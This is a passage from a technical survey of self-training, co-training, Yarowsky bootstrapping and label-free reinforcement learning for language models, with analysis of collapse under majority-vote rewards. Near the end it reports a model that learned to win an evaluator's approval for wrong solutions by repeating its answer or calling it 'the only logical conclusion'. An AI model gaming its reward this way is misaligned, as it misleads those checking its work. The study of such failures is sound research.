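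Balcan, Blum and Yang (2004), in *Co-Training and Expansion*, relaxed the condition much further. Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ now be the sets of positive examples that the two learners confidently recognise. The data expand by a factor *ε* if, for all such sets,

$$P(\text{exactly one is confident})\;\ge\;\varepsilon\,\min\{P(\text{both are}),\,P(\text{neither is})\}$$

If both learners are confident on 20 per cent of positive examples and neither is on 70 per cent, exactly one is confident on the remaining 10 per cent and can teach the other there. This satisfies the condition for *ε* = 0.5. The condition allows the views to be strongly dependent. In one of the paper's examples, the second view copies the first except for one randomly chosen coordinate, whose value is redrawn. Under this condition, the learners become confident on a few more examples in each round, which explains why practical co-training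 takes many rounds. Under the two stronger conditions, one round would be enough.

In return, the theorem requires learners that are right whenever they are confident. Balcan and colleagues simulated what happens when this condition fails, with 5,000 clusters per class in each view. Each cluster in one view was linked to three clusters in the other, and confidence spread along the links. In the three versions of the experiment, 10, 1 or 0.1 per cent of links led to the wrong class. Accuracy rose and then fell, because correct labels spread first but nothing stopped the wrong ones from spreading after them.

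Real language data produced a similar problem. Pierce and Cardie (2001), in *Limitations of co-training for natural language learning from large datasets*, used co-training to mark simple noun phrases in sentences. Co-training closed 36 per cent of the gap in error to a classifier trained on fully labelled data, but then the declining quality of its own labels prevented further progress. To remedy this, they had a person correct the labels.

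### Why rollouts are not views

Co-training requires the two views to be independent given the true answer, across all prompts that share that answer. Rollouts for the same prompt are independent only given that prompt. Some prompts are more likely than others to produce wrong answers, so if one rollout is wrong, a second rollout for the same prompt is more likely to be wrong too.

Suppose every question has two possible answers. On 70 per cent of questions, which are easy, each rollout is right with probability 0.9. On the other 30 per cent, it is right with probability 0.1. A single rollout is then right 66 per cent of the time. If two rollouts made independent errors given the true answer, both would be right with probability 0.66² and both wrong with probability 0.34², so when they agreed, they would be right 79 per cent of the time. In fact both are right on 57 per cent of questions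 and both wrong on 25 per cent, so agreeing answers are right only 70 per cent of the time. The accuracy of a majority vote also approaches 70 per cent as the number of rollouts grows, whereas with independent errors it would approach 100.

Two rollouts agree 82 per cent of the time on both easy and hard questions, since 0.9² + 0.1² is the same whichever answer is more likely. The rate of agreement therefore does not reveal how high the error is. The true error is 34 per cent, but under independence, 82 per cent agreement would imply an error of 10 per cent. The formula of Dasgupta and colleagues would put the error at no more than 28 per cent, if both answers are equally common.

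A second model with the same accuracy could do better if different questions were hard for it. The benefit depends on how many questions are hard for both models:

| Share of questions hard for both | Answers agree | Agreeing answers are right |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (the same model twice) | 82% | 70% |
| 15% | 63% | 75% |
| 9% (independent errors) | 55% | 79% |
| 0% | 44% | 87% |

When answers can be any number, two independent views would rarely make the same mistake, so their agreement would be stronger evidence that an answer is correct than in this two-answer example. It is therefore important to know how often two candidate views give the same wrong answer.

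### Different models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. They compared answers from 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard and 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. When two models were both wrong on HELM, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent at random.

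These rates affect the accuracy of pseudo-labels. Suppose two models are each right on 70 per cent of four-choice questions and fail independently. If their wrong answers match a third of the time, 94 per cent of the answers they agree on are right. If the wrong answers match 60 per cent of the time, this falls to 90 per cent. If the models also tend to fail on the same questions, so that both are wrong on 20 per cent of them instead of 9 per cent, it falls to 83 per cent.

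Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. Kim and colleagues cite concurrent work by Goel and colleagues that also found more similar mistakes among more capable models. A partner accurate enough to be useful is therefore less likely to make independent errors. Part of the overlap may come from the questions, since people write wrong options to be tempting and some answer keys contain errors. Wrong answers to open mathematics problems might coincide less often, but we can't tell from these leaderboards.

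Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, trained three models from different companies together: Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The models answer each problem in turn, in an order that changes every epoch, and each sees the answers before its own. The last response serves as the reference. For an earlier response $y_i$ to problem *x*, the method calculates how much that response helps its own model to predict the reference $y_N$:

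$$r_i=\log p_i(y_N\mid x,y_i)-\log p_i(y_N\mid x)$$

Each model then trains on its own response, with a weight that falls as $r_i$ rises. The weight is 0.5 when the response does not help predict the reference and 0.12 when $r_i$ is 6.

Feng and colleagues explain that this corrects the models that disagree most with the group, but their published algorithm doesn't do that. Training on a response makes it more probable, so giving more weight to responses that don't fit the reference reinforces them more than those that do. If the experiments used the algorithm as written, their gains must have another cause.

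The gains averaged 2.2 points on the MATH-500 problems with whole-number answers, 3.0 on systems of equations and 4.3 on arithmetic word problems. Some of the gains come from ordinary self-training, in which a model trains alone on its own answers. On MATH-500, a model trained this way ended only 0.7 to 2.1 points behind the version trained with peers, and results varied by 1 to 2 points between random seeds. For Qwen, the gap was larger on the other two sets, at 5.3 and 7.0 points.

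The three models have different weights and training data, but they are not independent views, because each model is shown the earlier answers and one model's mistake can easily spread to the rest. Asking them separately would avoid that, but a vote among unequal models can be less accurate than the best model alone. After training, a majority vote among the three was right on 30.9 per cent of the MATH-500 problems, while Qwen alone was right on 33.8 per cent. On systems of equations, the vote scored 16.1 per cent and Qwen 25.5 per cent.

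Some evidence suggests that another model can provide useful information. Feng and colleagues sampled several solutions from one of three models, then had each of the three choose the solution it gave the highest probability. In most cases, the best choice came from a model that had not written the solutions. But two of the three models were always in that position, so this would happen two thirds of the time by chance.

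### Original and reworded questions

A reworded question can also serve as a second view, since some mistakes depend on how a question is phrased. In the first form of *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the model answers the original question and a reworded one eight times each. The majority answer to each wording becomes the pseudo-label for the other.

Suppose the most common answer is 290 on the original wording and 300, the correct answer, on the rewording. The method rewards 300 on the original and 290 on the rewording. One of the two labels is still wrong, so exchanging them doesn't make the labels more accurate on average. But neither wording's most common answer is rewarded on that same wording, which makes it harder for an error to grow. If 290 is the most common answer on both, the exchange changes nothing.

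In the experiments, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the rewordings. It supplied no answers, but the smaller models did benefit from its ability to restate a problem correctly. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also trained with an ordinary majority vote on the same questions, with both wordings but no exchange of labels. This makes it possible to separate the effect of exchanging labels from that of having more questions. The average accuracies on MATH-500, GSM8K, AMC and AIME 2024, in per cent, were:

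| Training on MATH | Qwen3-8B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, original questions | 58.6 | 38.8 |
| Majority vote, both wordings | 59.8 | 40.0 |
| Labels exchanged between wordings | 60.3 | 40.9 |

Most of the improvement came from the extra questions, as it did for Bai and colleagues. Exchanging labels added 0.5 points for one model and 0.9 for the other.

The exchange kept training stable on MATH, but accuracy still collapsed on DAPO-14k, a set of about 14,000 competition problems. The researchers suggest that the rewordings of DAPO-14k were too similar to the originals. Rewording raised sentence complexity, as rated by another model, by 9 per cent on MATH and 4 per cent on DAPO-14k. This fits the theory, since near-copies should produce the same mistakes, but the two sets also differ in other ways.

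Rewordings of a question are at best partly independent views, because a misconception about the mathematics persists however the question is worded, as does a tendency to give the same answer to every question.

### A slower copy of the model

The second form of Co-rewarding uses only the original questions but takes the labels from a teacher, which is a slowly changing average of the model's own past versions. At the start, each training step replaces about 1 per cent of the teacher's parameters with the current model's, so it takes around 70 steps to replace half of them. The pace then slows further. A third form combines the teacher with the exchange between wordings. Trained on DAPO-14k, Qwen3-4B-Base reached these accuracies:

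| Source of the labels | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model's majority vote | 73.4 | 64.1 | 40.8 |
| Exchange between wordings | 73.8 | 75.9 | 43.8 |
| Slow teacher | 77.8 | 91.9 | 48.5 |
| Slow teacher and exchange | 79.2 | 90.5 | 49.0 |
| True answers | 83.6 | 85.1 | 52.9 |

The slow teacher even beat true answers on GSM8K, but this probably reflects formatting. Before training, the model solved 71 per cent of the competition problems in MATH-500 and only 26 per cent of the much easier problems in GSM8K, so many of its GSM8K failures can't have been due to poor reasoning. True answers remained clearly ahead in the other two columns, which are better evidence.

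The teacher is the least independent of these second views. It starts as an exact copy of the model and answers the same prompts, so it starts with the same errors. Yet on DAPO-14k it helped much more than the rewordings, the opposite of what we would expect if independence explained the results. It probably helped more because an error that appears during training takes many steps to reach the teacher, which meanwhile continues to reward other answers.

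The delay can't remove errors that were there from the start, and the pseudo-labels don't improve if the teacher never changes. With a fixed teacher, their accuracy stayed at about 25 per cent throughout training. With the slowly changing teacher, it rose steadily. When the labels came from the current model's own vote, accuracy rose briefly and then fell to almost zero.

### Solving and checking

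Checking a solution is a different task from writing one, so a model that makes a mistake when solving a problem might notice it when checking. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains one model in both roles. The model writes 32 solutions to a problem, and a majority vote selects the answer. The model then checks up to eight of the solutions that reached that answer, and the problem stays in training only if more than half of those checked pass.

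The checker's training labels come from the same vote. It earns a reward for approving a solution with the winning answer and for rejecting one with the rarest answer. Training uses equal numbers of each kind of solution. When Pan and colleagues combined majority votes with an earlier method that lacked this balance, the checker came to reject almost everything and accuracy fell from about 45 per cent to nearly zero.

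Their headline result is that the accuracy of the model's judgements about its own answers rose from about 55 to over 85 per cent. That is the result for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, and the other two models reached 81 and 77 per cent. But a checker that approved every answer would also become more accurate as the answers improved. The table compares the two, in per cent:

| Model | Answers right, before | Judgements right, before | Answers right, after | Judgements right, after |
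|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.1 | 54.0 | 76.8 | 86.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 53.5 | 55.8 | 69.0 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 42.7 | 57.0 | 55.9 | 77.2 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, approving every answer would have been right 50.1 per cent of the time before training and 76.8 per cent after it. The checker's advantage over this rule grew from 4 to 10 points, much less than the headline gain. The checkers also became better at judging answers that weren't their model's own. Their scores rose on mathematical solutions from RewardBench, an outside test, with the Llama model going from 58.6 to 70.0.

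During training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base went from discarding about 22 per cent of wrong answers to nearly 50 per cent, while discarding only about 5 per cent of right ones. If the vote is right on 75 per cent of problems, filtering at the final rates leaves labels that are 85 per cent correct, even if the vote itself doesn't improve. Reported label accuracy rose from 75 to 88 per cent, so much of this increase may come from dropping problems.

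CoVerRL improved the solver moderately. Averaged over four benchmarks, its first answers were 2.7 to 3.8 percentage points more accurate than those of models trained with TTRL. On MATH-500, Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 69.0 per cent with CoVerRL and 65.1 per cent with TTRL. It still scored 67.1 per cent with CoVerRL when the filter was removed, so about half the gain came from other parts of the method, such as practice in checking and revising solutions.

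The checker catches many confident errors, so it has some information that the vote lacks. But the solver and checker share parameters, and the vote trains the checker. When a wrong majority answer passes the filter, the next update teaches the solver to give that answer and the checker to approve it, so their errors become more alike. Testing answers by running a program would not have this weakness.

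On the mathematics benchmarks, all three trained checkers were less accurate on the harder sets. After training, Qwen2.5-7B answered 14.6 per cent of AIME 2024 problems correctly on the first attempt, and 58.8 per cent of its judgements on that set were right. A checker that rejected every answer would have been right 85.4 per cent of the time. The trained checker must have approved at least 31 per cent of the wrong answers, even if it also rejected all the correct ones.

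## Bootstrapping from seeds: the Yarowsky algorithm

Co-training needs two descriptions of every example, while the Yarowsky algorithm, which is three years older, needs only one classifier and a few starting rules, called seeds. Growing a classifier from seeds is known as bootstrapping. In *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (1995), Yarowsky used the algorithm to decide which of two senses an ambiguous word has each time it occurs.

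### Two senses of "plant"

Yarowsky's example is the word "plant", which can mean a living thing or a factory and occurs 7,538 times in the text collection. The seeds are "life" for the first sense and "manufacturing" for the second. Labelling every occurrence near a seed word marks 82 as living things and 106 as factories, and leaves 98 per cent unlabelled.

From these 188 examples the algorithm builds a decision list, which ranks clues by how strongly they favour one sense. A clue is a word in a particular position, such as directly before "plant" or within ten words of it. The score of a clue *c* is

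$$\text{score}(c)=\left|\log\frac{P(\text{living}\mid c)}{P(\text{factory}\mid c)}\right|$$

A clue that goes with living plants in 98 of 100 cases scores 3.9. Smoothing keeps the score finite for clues that have occurred with only one sense. The seed words top the first list, which already includes "animal" as a clue for living plants and "employee" and "assembly plant" as clues for factories.

The algorithm then labels each occurrence by its highest-ranking clue if the resulting probability is above a threshold. The newly labelled occurrences contain further clues, which go into the next list. By the end, "plant growth" and "car" are at the top of the list, and broader clues have displaced the seeds. Using only the strongest clue avoids counting the same evidence twice, since "plant life" and "life within ten words" often match the same instance of "life".

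The algorithm can revise its labels. If new examples weaken the clue behind a label and the label's probability drops below the threshold, the occurrence goes back to the unlabelled pool and may later get the other label. Yarowsky found that this usually corrects early mistakes, but that a strong clue can stay associated with the wrong sense. To correct such clues, the algorithm widens the window of nearby words once the labels stop changing, and varies the threshold at random.

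The last component is the "one sense per discourse" rule. In 37,232 hand-labelled occurrences of ten words, a word that appeared more than once in a document had its majority sense for that document 99.8 per cent of the time. The algorithm can therefore extend a word's dominant label in a document to its unlabelled occurrences there and override uncertain labels that disagree. If the labels are badly split, the algorithm returns all of the word's occurrences in that document to the unlabelled pool.

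### Where the accuracy comes from

Yarowsky tested the algorithm on 12 words, with these average accuracies:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the more common sense | 63.9% |
| One seed word per sense | 90.6% |
| Seeds from dictionary definitions | 94.8% |
| Seeds from a quickly hand-checked list | 95.5% |
| Dictionary seeds, discourse rule applied at the end | 96.1% |
| Dictionary seeds, discourse rule applied every round | 96.5% |
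| Supervised training, no discourse rule | 96.1% |

The reported accuracy of over 96 per cent depends on the discourse rule, which the supervised classifier didn't have. Without that rule, self-training comes close to supervised training but doesn't beat it.

Using dictionary seeds instead of one seed per sense raised average accuracy by 4.2 points, but 3.0 of those points came from a single word, "sake" (benefit or Japanese drink). With one seed per sense, the algorithm got "sake" right only 59.6 per cent of the time, when always choosing the more common sense would have scored 82.8. Dictionary seeds raised this to 95.8 per cent. On the other 11 words, the average gain was 1.3 points. A bad seed is therefore rare but can ruin a classifier, and relabelling didn't fix the one for "sake". Yarowsky explains that the process can correct a few misleading seeds if most of the others are consistent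 with each other, which is impossible when each sense has only one seed.

The discourse rule cuts the error from 5.2 to 3.5 per cent. Applying it just once, to the finished labels, cuts the error to 3.9 per cent, so most of the reduction comes from correcting those labels. The rule has no effect on the half of all occurrences that are alone in their document.

### What Abney proved

Abney (2004), in *Understanding the Yarowsky Algorithm*, looked for a quantity that the algorithm improves in every round. For an example *x*, let $\pi_x(j)$ be the classifier's probability for label *j*. Let $\phi_x(j)$ be 1 for the label the example currently has and 0 for the others, or $1/L$ for each of the *L* possible labels if it has none. Abney's objective is the cross-entropy

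$$H=\sum_x\sum_j \phi_x(j)\,\log\frac{1}{\pi_x(j)}$$

Minimising *H* maximises the likelihood of the current labels and also favours labelling everything. Suppose the classifier gives an occurrence of "plant" a 70 per cent chance of being a living thing. The occurrence adds 0.78 to *H* if unlabelled, 0.36 if labelled living and 1.20 if labelled factory. The algorithm labels it living, and *H* falls. Refitting the classifier might then raise the probability to 90 per cent, reducing the contribution to 0.11.

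Abney proved that alternating these two steps lowers *H* in each round until it reaches a critical point, where no small change has a first-order effect. The proof requires a learner that brings its predictions closer to the current labels whenever it can. It also requires two changes to the loop. A labelled example can never become unlabelled, and any preference above $1/L$ is enough for a label, so with two senses 51 per cent would do. (A threshold that gradually fell to $1/L$ would also work.) These changes make the algorithm easier to analyse, but they remove two of Yarowsky's protections against mistakes.

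Abney could prove nothing about the original decision list. One variant with a guarantee for *H* uses a quite different learner. A closer variant averages an example's clues where Yarowsky takes the strongest, and Abney analysed it through a second objective:

$$K=-\sum_{x}\,\sum_{c\,\in\,C(x)}\,\sum_{j}\phi_x(j)\,\log\theta_c(j)$$

$C(x)$ is the set of clues in example *x*, and $\theta_c(j)$ is the probability that clue *c* gives to label *j*. If every example has *m* clues, *K*/*m* is an upper bound on *H*, so reducing *K* lowers that bound. Another group of variants updates one clue at a time, which allows one of them to keep Yarowsky's original smoothing.

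Haffari and Sarkar (2007), in *Analysis of Semi-Supervised Learning with the Yarowsky Algorithm*, found an error in the proof for the averaging variant. That variant chooses the label with the highest average probability, but *K* is lowest for the label with the highest product of probabilities. Suppose an occurrence has three clues, which give "living" probabilities of 80, 80 and 1 per cent. The average is 54 per cent, so the algorithm chooses "living". The products are 0.0064 for "living" and 0.0396 for "factory", so *K* would be lower with "factory". Haffari and Sarkar repaired the result by replacing the logarithms with squared distances. The contribution of each clue to the objective then becomes

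$$\sum_j\bigl(\theta_c(j)^2-2\,\phi_x(j)\,\theta_c(j)\bigr)$$

Only the second term depends on the example's label, and its sum over the clues is lowest for the label with the highest average. The repaired objective isn't convex, so the algorithm may stop at a suboptimal solution, and where it stops depends on how the labels spread.

### A better objective with worse labels

The true labels appear in these objectives only through the seeds. If the occurrence with a 70 per cent chance of having the "living" sense really refers to a factory, labelling it "living" lowers *H* just as much as if the label were right.

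Abney's condition for reducing *K* to zero shows the same thing for a whole dataset. Two occurrences are connected if they share a clue. *K* can reach zero if no chain of connections joins seeds with different labels. If a group of connected occurrences contains only "living" seeds, labelling the whole group "living" is a perfect solution as measured by *K*, even if most of the occurrences refer to factories.

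*Bootstrapping via Graph Propagation* (Whitney and Sarkar, 2012) tested several versions of the algorithm. One task was to sort names from the *New York Times* into people, organisations and places, starting from seven seed rules. The seed rules alone classified 11.3 per cent of the test names correctly, and the basic Yarowsky algorithm reached 81.2 per cent. A "cautious" version reached 91.1 per cent. It starts with only the five reliable rules per label that apply most widely, and admits five more in each round.

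Whitney and Sarkar also built a version that lowers an objective closely related to Haffari and Sarkar's. It scored 80.4 per cent. Adding caution raised this to 90.2 per cent, although the objective then no longer clearly fell. On the two senses of "sentence", caution raised the same version's accuracy from 55.3 to 74.2 per cent. They suspect that the version without caution makes an early mistake that it can't undo. But caution slightly lowered the basic algorithm's accuracy on "drug", a task with only 134 training examples.

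On "land", most of the algorithms ended up giving every example the same sense, which scored 78.4 per cent because that sense was common. These methods can therefore produce a constant answer on real data.

In theory, too, the value of selecting labels depends on how training proceeds. *Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers* shows that choosing reliable pseudo-labels helps a simple classifier when it trains for only a few rounds, with large changes in each. TTRL makes many small updates, so it may not need a strict threshold to the same degree.

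### How a word list forgets its seeds

Bootstrapping can also build lists of words, such as the names of countries. The program finds phrases that contain the seed words, then finds other words that occur in those phrases, and repeats. Ambiguous words and overly general phrases gradually bring in members of other categories, a problem called semantic drift.

In 2008 Komachi and colleagues used a graph of words and phrases to analyse a simplified version of Espresso, one such program. Let the vector *w* contain a score for each word, and let the matrix *M* have a 1 wherever a phrase occurs with a word and a 0 elsewhere. Each round scores the phrases by adding up the scores of their words, and then scores the words by adding up the scores of their phrases. After *n* rounds,

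$$w_n\;\propto\;(M^{\top}M)^n\,w_0$$

where $w_0$ marks the seeds. Multiplying repeatedly by the same matrix turns the scores towards its leading eigenvector, the direction that the matrix stretches most. If chains of shared phrases connect all the words, that direction is the same for every choice of seeds. The final ranking depends only on which words and phrases have the most connections.

Take four words and three phrases. "Embassy in …" occurs with Peru and Turkey, "roast …" with turkey, chicken and duck, and "… soup" with chicken and duck. The program ignores capital letters, and the only seed is Peru. The shares of the total score develop as follows:

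| Round | Peru | Turkey/turkey | Chicken | Duck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29% | 43% | 14% | 14% |
| 3 | 17% | 34% | 24% | 24% |
| 5 | 9% | 28% | 32% | 32% |
| Limit | 7% | 26% | 33% | 33% |

The list of countries ends up with chicken and duck at the top and its seed at the bottom. Starting from "chicken" leads to the same limit. Stopping after two rounds would have kept both countries above the food.

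Holding the seeds fixed prevents this. In a graph that Haffari and Sarkar describe, the seeds keep their labels and every other word or phrase takes the average of its neighbours' label probabilities. With Peru fixed as a country and duck as a food, Turkey ends up with a 47 per cent probability of being a country and chicken with 13 per cent. Swapping the seeds' labels would swap the results, so the seeds still determine what the categories mean.

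### Seeds and thresholds in a language model

For a language model, pretraining supplies the seeds, but later training can overwrite them. Each update changes the parameters that store what the model learned in pretraining, and the updated model produces the next vote. The penalty for moving away from the original model is the closest equivalent to a fixed seed, but it preserves wrong initial answers as well as right ones.

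As word lists drift, the word scores stop depending on their starting point, whereas majority-vote training on a single problem usually strengthens the answer that was most common at the start. Drift more closely resembles what happens across problems. Because all problems share one set of parameters, an answer or habit that is right on some can spread to others where it is wrong, much as "turkey" led from countries to food. At the extreme, a model gives the same answer to every question.

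Yarowsky's algorithm trusts a clue such as "plant species" because it fits the labels of many separate occurrences. Vote share, the obvious counterpart in reinforcement learning without labels, measures only how consistently the model gives one answer to one prompt. A clue's score can also fall when new examples contradict it, and if it falls below the threshold, the affected occurrences return to the unlabelled pool. But training on a majority answer tends to raise its vote share, so a wrong answer that has passed a vote-share threshold will seldom fall below it again.

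### Is there a "one sense per discourse" for mathematics?

The discourse rule links examples that have the same label for a reason independent of the classifier, and hand-labelled data had confirmed the rule before training began. The local evidence also varies within a document. One occurrence of "plant" may be next to "cell" and another next to "animal", so a clue that misleads the classifier in one sentence may be absent from the next. If the classifier labelled each of five occurrences correctly 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors, their majority label would be correct 99.9 per cent of the time.

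Faithful rewordings of a problem are the nearest equivalent. However, a misconception about the mathematics affects every rewording, whereas the clues in a document vary from sentence to sentence.

Problems with several parts might offer a better check. If the model has to find a triangle's area in one part and its height in another, the two answers must be consistent, although it may reach them by different methods. This check would work like the discourse rule where it applied, but most competition problems require only a single answer. Yarowsky's rule applied to half of all occurrences without anyone having to construct the links.

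### Fixed and refreshed labels

Yarowsky's algorithm recomputes its labels in every round, as TTRL does. A language model can instead vote once before training and keep the winning answers as fixed labels.

Early work on language models used fixed labels. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2023), Jiaxin Huang and colleagues sampled several solutions to each question, kept those that reached the majority answer and fine-tuned the model on them. They generated all the labels before fine-tuning started, so a mistake the model picked up during fine-tuning couldn't affect them.

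Whether refreshing helps depends on how many labels it corrects and how many it spoils. Let *a* be the share of labels that are right, *g* the share of wrong labels that a new vote corrects, and *l* the share of right labels that it loses. The new accuracy is

$$a'=a+g\,(1-a)-l\,a$$

which is an improvement only if $g/l$ is greater than $a/(1-a)$. If 60 per cent of the labels are right and the new vote loses a tenth of them, it has to correct more than 15 per cent of the wrong ones. At 80 per cent accuracy and the same rate of loss, it has to correct more than 40 per cent. Refreshing therefore becomes harder to justify as the labels improve, unless the rate of loss falls too.

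In *Co-rewarding*, refreshed labels kept improving when a slowly changing teacher supplied them, but became almost all wrong when the current model supplied them. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training was much more stable with labels from a single vote by the untrained model than with refreshed labels, and accuracy on other problems was about the same. A model can evidently learn a good deal from labels that never improve, so TTRL's success doesn't by itself show that refreshing the labels is necessary.

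Refreshed labels worked well in image classification when true labels guided them. *Meta Pseudo Labels* (Pham, Dai and colleagues, 2021) trained a teacher and a student together and adjusted the teacher according to how well the student did on labelled images. The method reached 90.2 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, 1.6 points above the previous best. The labelled images showed when the teacher's labels were making the student worse, so the teacher could be corrected. In TTRL, training on a new vote can make the model worse and still raise its reward, because the reward measures only agreement.

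## Confirmation bias and collapse

A classifier that trains on its own wrong labels becomes more confident in them, which makes them harder to correct later. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) call this confirmation bias in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, and define it as overfitting to incorrect pseudo-labels that the network predicted. They studied it in image classifiers. In language models, similar feedback can go further, until the model gives the same answer to every question.

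### Confirmation bias in image classifiers

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Arazo and colleagues gave a network the true labels of 500 or 4,000 of them and used the network's own predictions as labels for the rest, updating these after every pass through the data. They then tried two remedies. The first, mixup, trains the network on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportions, which makes its predictions less confident. The second puts at least 16 truly labelled images in every batch of 100, whereas an ordinary batch contains about one when only 500 images are labelled.

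| Training | Error with 500 labels | Error with 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels, no remedy | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| 16 labelled images per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| Both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

With 500 labels, plain pseudo-labelling probably increased the error. A network trained only on the 500 labelled images had an error of 43.6 per cent, although the comparison isn't exact because that network also had stronger data augmentation. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) also reports that confirmation bias gets worse as true labels become scarcer, and label-free reinforcement learning uses no true labels.

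Arazo and colleagues tracked the bias during training by measuring how far the network's predictions were from uniform on the images it got wrong. This measure rose sharply when they used no remedy. It has the same formula as self-certainty, apart from a constant. Intuitor therefore maximises nearly the same measure in language models that was a symptom of the problem in image classifiers, although Intuitor applies it to every token and not only to mistakes.

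### Hardening, loss of variety and a constant answer

In a collapse, reward keeps rising while accuracy falls. Papers also use "collapse", along with "mode collapse" and "reward hacking", for three changes in a model's answers that have different consequences.

Training can reinforce a wrong answer to one problem until the model gives it every time. The model then loses whatever accuracy it had on that problem, but its accuracy on other problems does not change.

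A model can also lose variety, giving only one answer to a problem where it used to give several. *JURY-RL* (2026) counted the different answers per problem during training. The count fell quickly under majority voting, until a single answer dominated each problem, but stayed high under a reward based on formal proofs. Losing variety lowers pass@k, but it can raise single-sample accuracy to the level of the majority vote.

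Finally, a model can give the same answer to every problem. Its accuracy then equals the share of problems that have that answer, which is usually close to zero. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions. On a problem about how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water for a given concentration, the model correctly works out 68.4 grams and then gives 0 as its final answer. On a problem about the maximum speed of a wheel, it derives the right formula and again answers 0. In these two responses, the reasoning was still sound and only the final answer, which the majority vote is based on, was wrong.

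Vote agreement approaches 100 per cent in all three cases, so it can't tell them apart. Comparing the answers to different problems can.

Final scores on small test sets show that hardening is common even in successful runs. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* scores models on AIME by their average accuracy over 32 answers to each of 30 problems. A model that gets each problem either always right or always wrong must score a multiple of 3.33 per cent. Of the eight TTRL runs on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 that finished without collapsing, five ended on such a multiple (3.3 twice, 13.3, 16.7 and 20.0), which would be very unlikely by chance. All five had improved on their starting scores, so a model can harden extensively and still become more accurate.

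### Runs that rose and then fell

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a majority-vote reward on DAPO, a set of 17,398 competition problems. Accuracy on three other problem sets at first rose as fast as with gold rewards, peaked after about 400 to 600 steps at roughly twice its original level, and then fell. At the same point, the reward and the divergence from the base model both jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every prompt with some incoherent text and the answer 1 (one complete response was the word "espionage", a dash and a boxed 1).

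The text in these responses was close to random, so the model's tokens had become less predictable even though its answers no longer varied. Low token entropy is therefore an unreliable warning that a model has started giving the same answer every time.

He and colleagues looked for settings that would prevent the decline. They compared five self-generated rewards using Qwen3-1.7B-Base and the DAPO problems, varying the sampling temperature, the number of rollouts, the batch size per update and the penalty for moving away from the base model. The decline eventually occurred under nearly all settings. The most stable combination for majority voting lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

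More rollouts made majority-vote training collapse sooner. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 rollouts per problem and within 220 steps with 16, but with eight it completed a full pass of about 270 steps without collapsing. The voting theorems would suggest the opposite, since a larger vote finds the model's true majority more reliably. A likely reason is that larger groups are less often unanimous and so keep producing updates. When the leading answer has 98 per cent of the probability, only 52 per cent of groups of 32 are unanimous, compared with 85 per cent of groups of eight.

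The size of the training set made a larger difference. He and colleagues trained on subsets of DAPO ranging from 32 to 16,384 problems, each for 600 steps of 32 problems. Runs on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs on 512 or more collapsed. Repeating the three smallest sizes with three random seeds gave the same result. After 600 steps, the model trained on 32 problems had a divergence of 0.057 from the base model, about half that of the model trained on 512. The researchers suggest that a model can memorise answers to a few problems through small, local changes, while training on a large set changes its general behaviour.

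They also trained the model on 32 problems for which the base model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40 per cent of the vote. After 100 steps, every majority answer was still wrong and agreement was still rising. Training had reinforced the wrong answers to these problems, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC improved.

The failure of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2025 doesn't contradict this, because the model was tested on the same 30 problems it was trained on. Over 240 passes, its accuracy fell to zero while agreement rose. It could solve almost none of the problems at the start, so reinforcing its wrong answers was enough to bring accuracy to zero. The model with 32 wrong majorities would also have scored zero if tested on its training problems. The AIME 2025 result could occur without the model giving the same answer to all 30 problems, and it is little evidence of how the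 model would have done on other problems.

The same rise and fall can occur without a vote. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model's reward comes from an evaluator's answers to questions about its solution, such as whether it is correct. Late in training, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept increasing. The model had learned to get a "yes" for wrong solutions by repeating its final answer or adding that this answer was "the only logical conclusion".

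### Why a constant answer earns full reward

If every rollout for a problem gives the answer 1, then 1 wins the vote and every rollout earns the reward. A model that always answers 1 therefore gets the highest possible reward on every problem, regardless of the question. Shafayat and colleagues give this as the reason to expect collapse.

But many other models reach the same maximum, including one that always solves every problem correctly and one that gives each problem its own fixed wrong answer. A model only has to answer a given problem the same way every time. Giving one constant answer to all problems gets no more reward than these alternatives, so the reward alone doesn't explain why training ends there.

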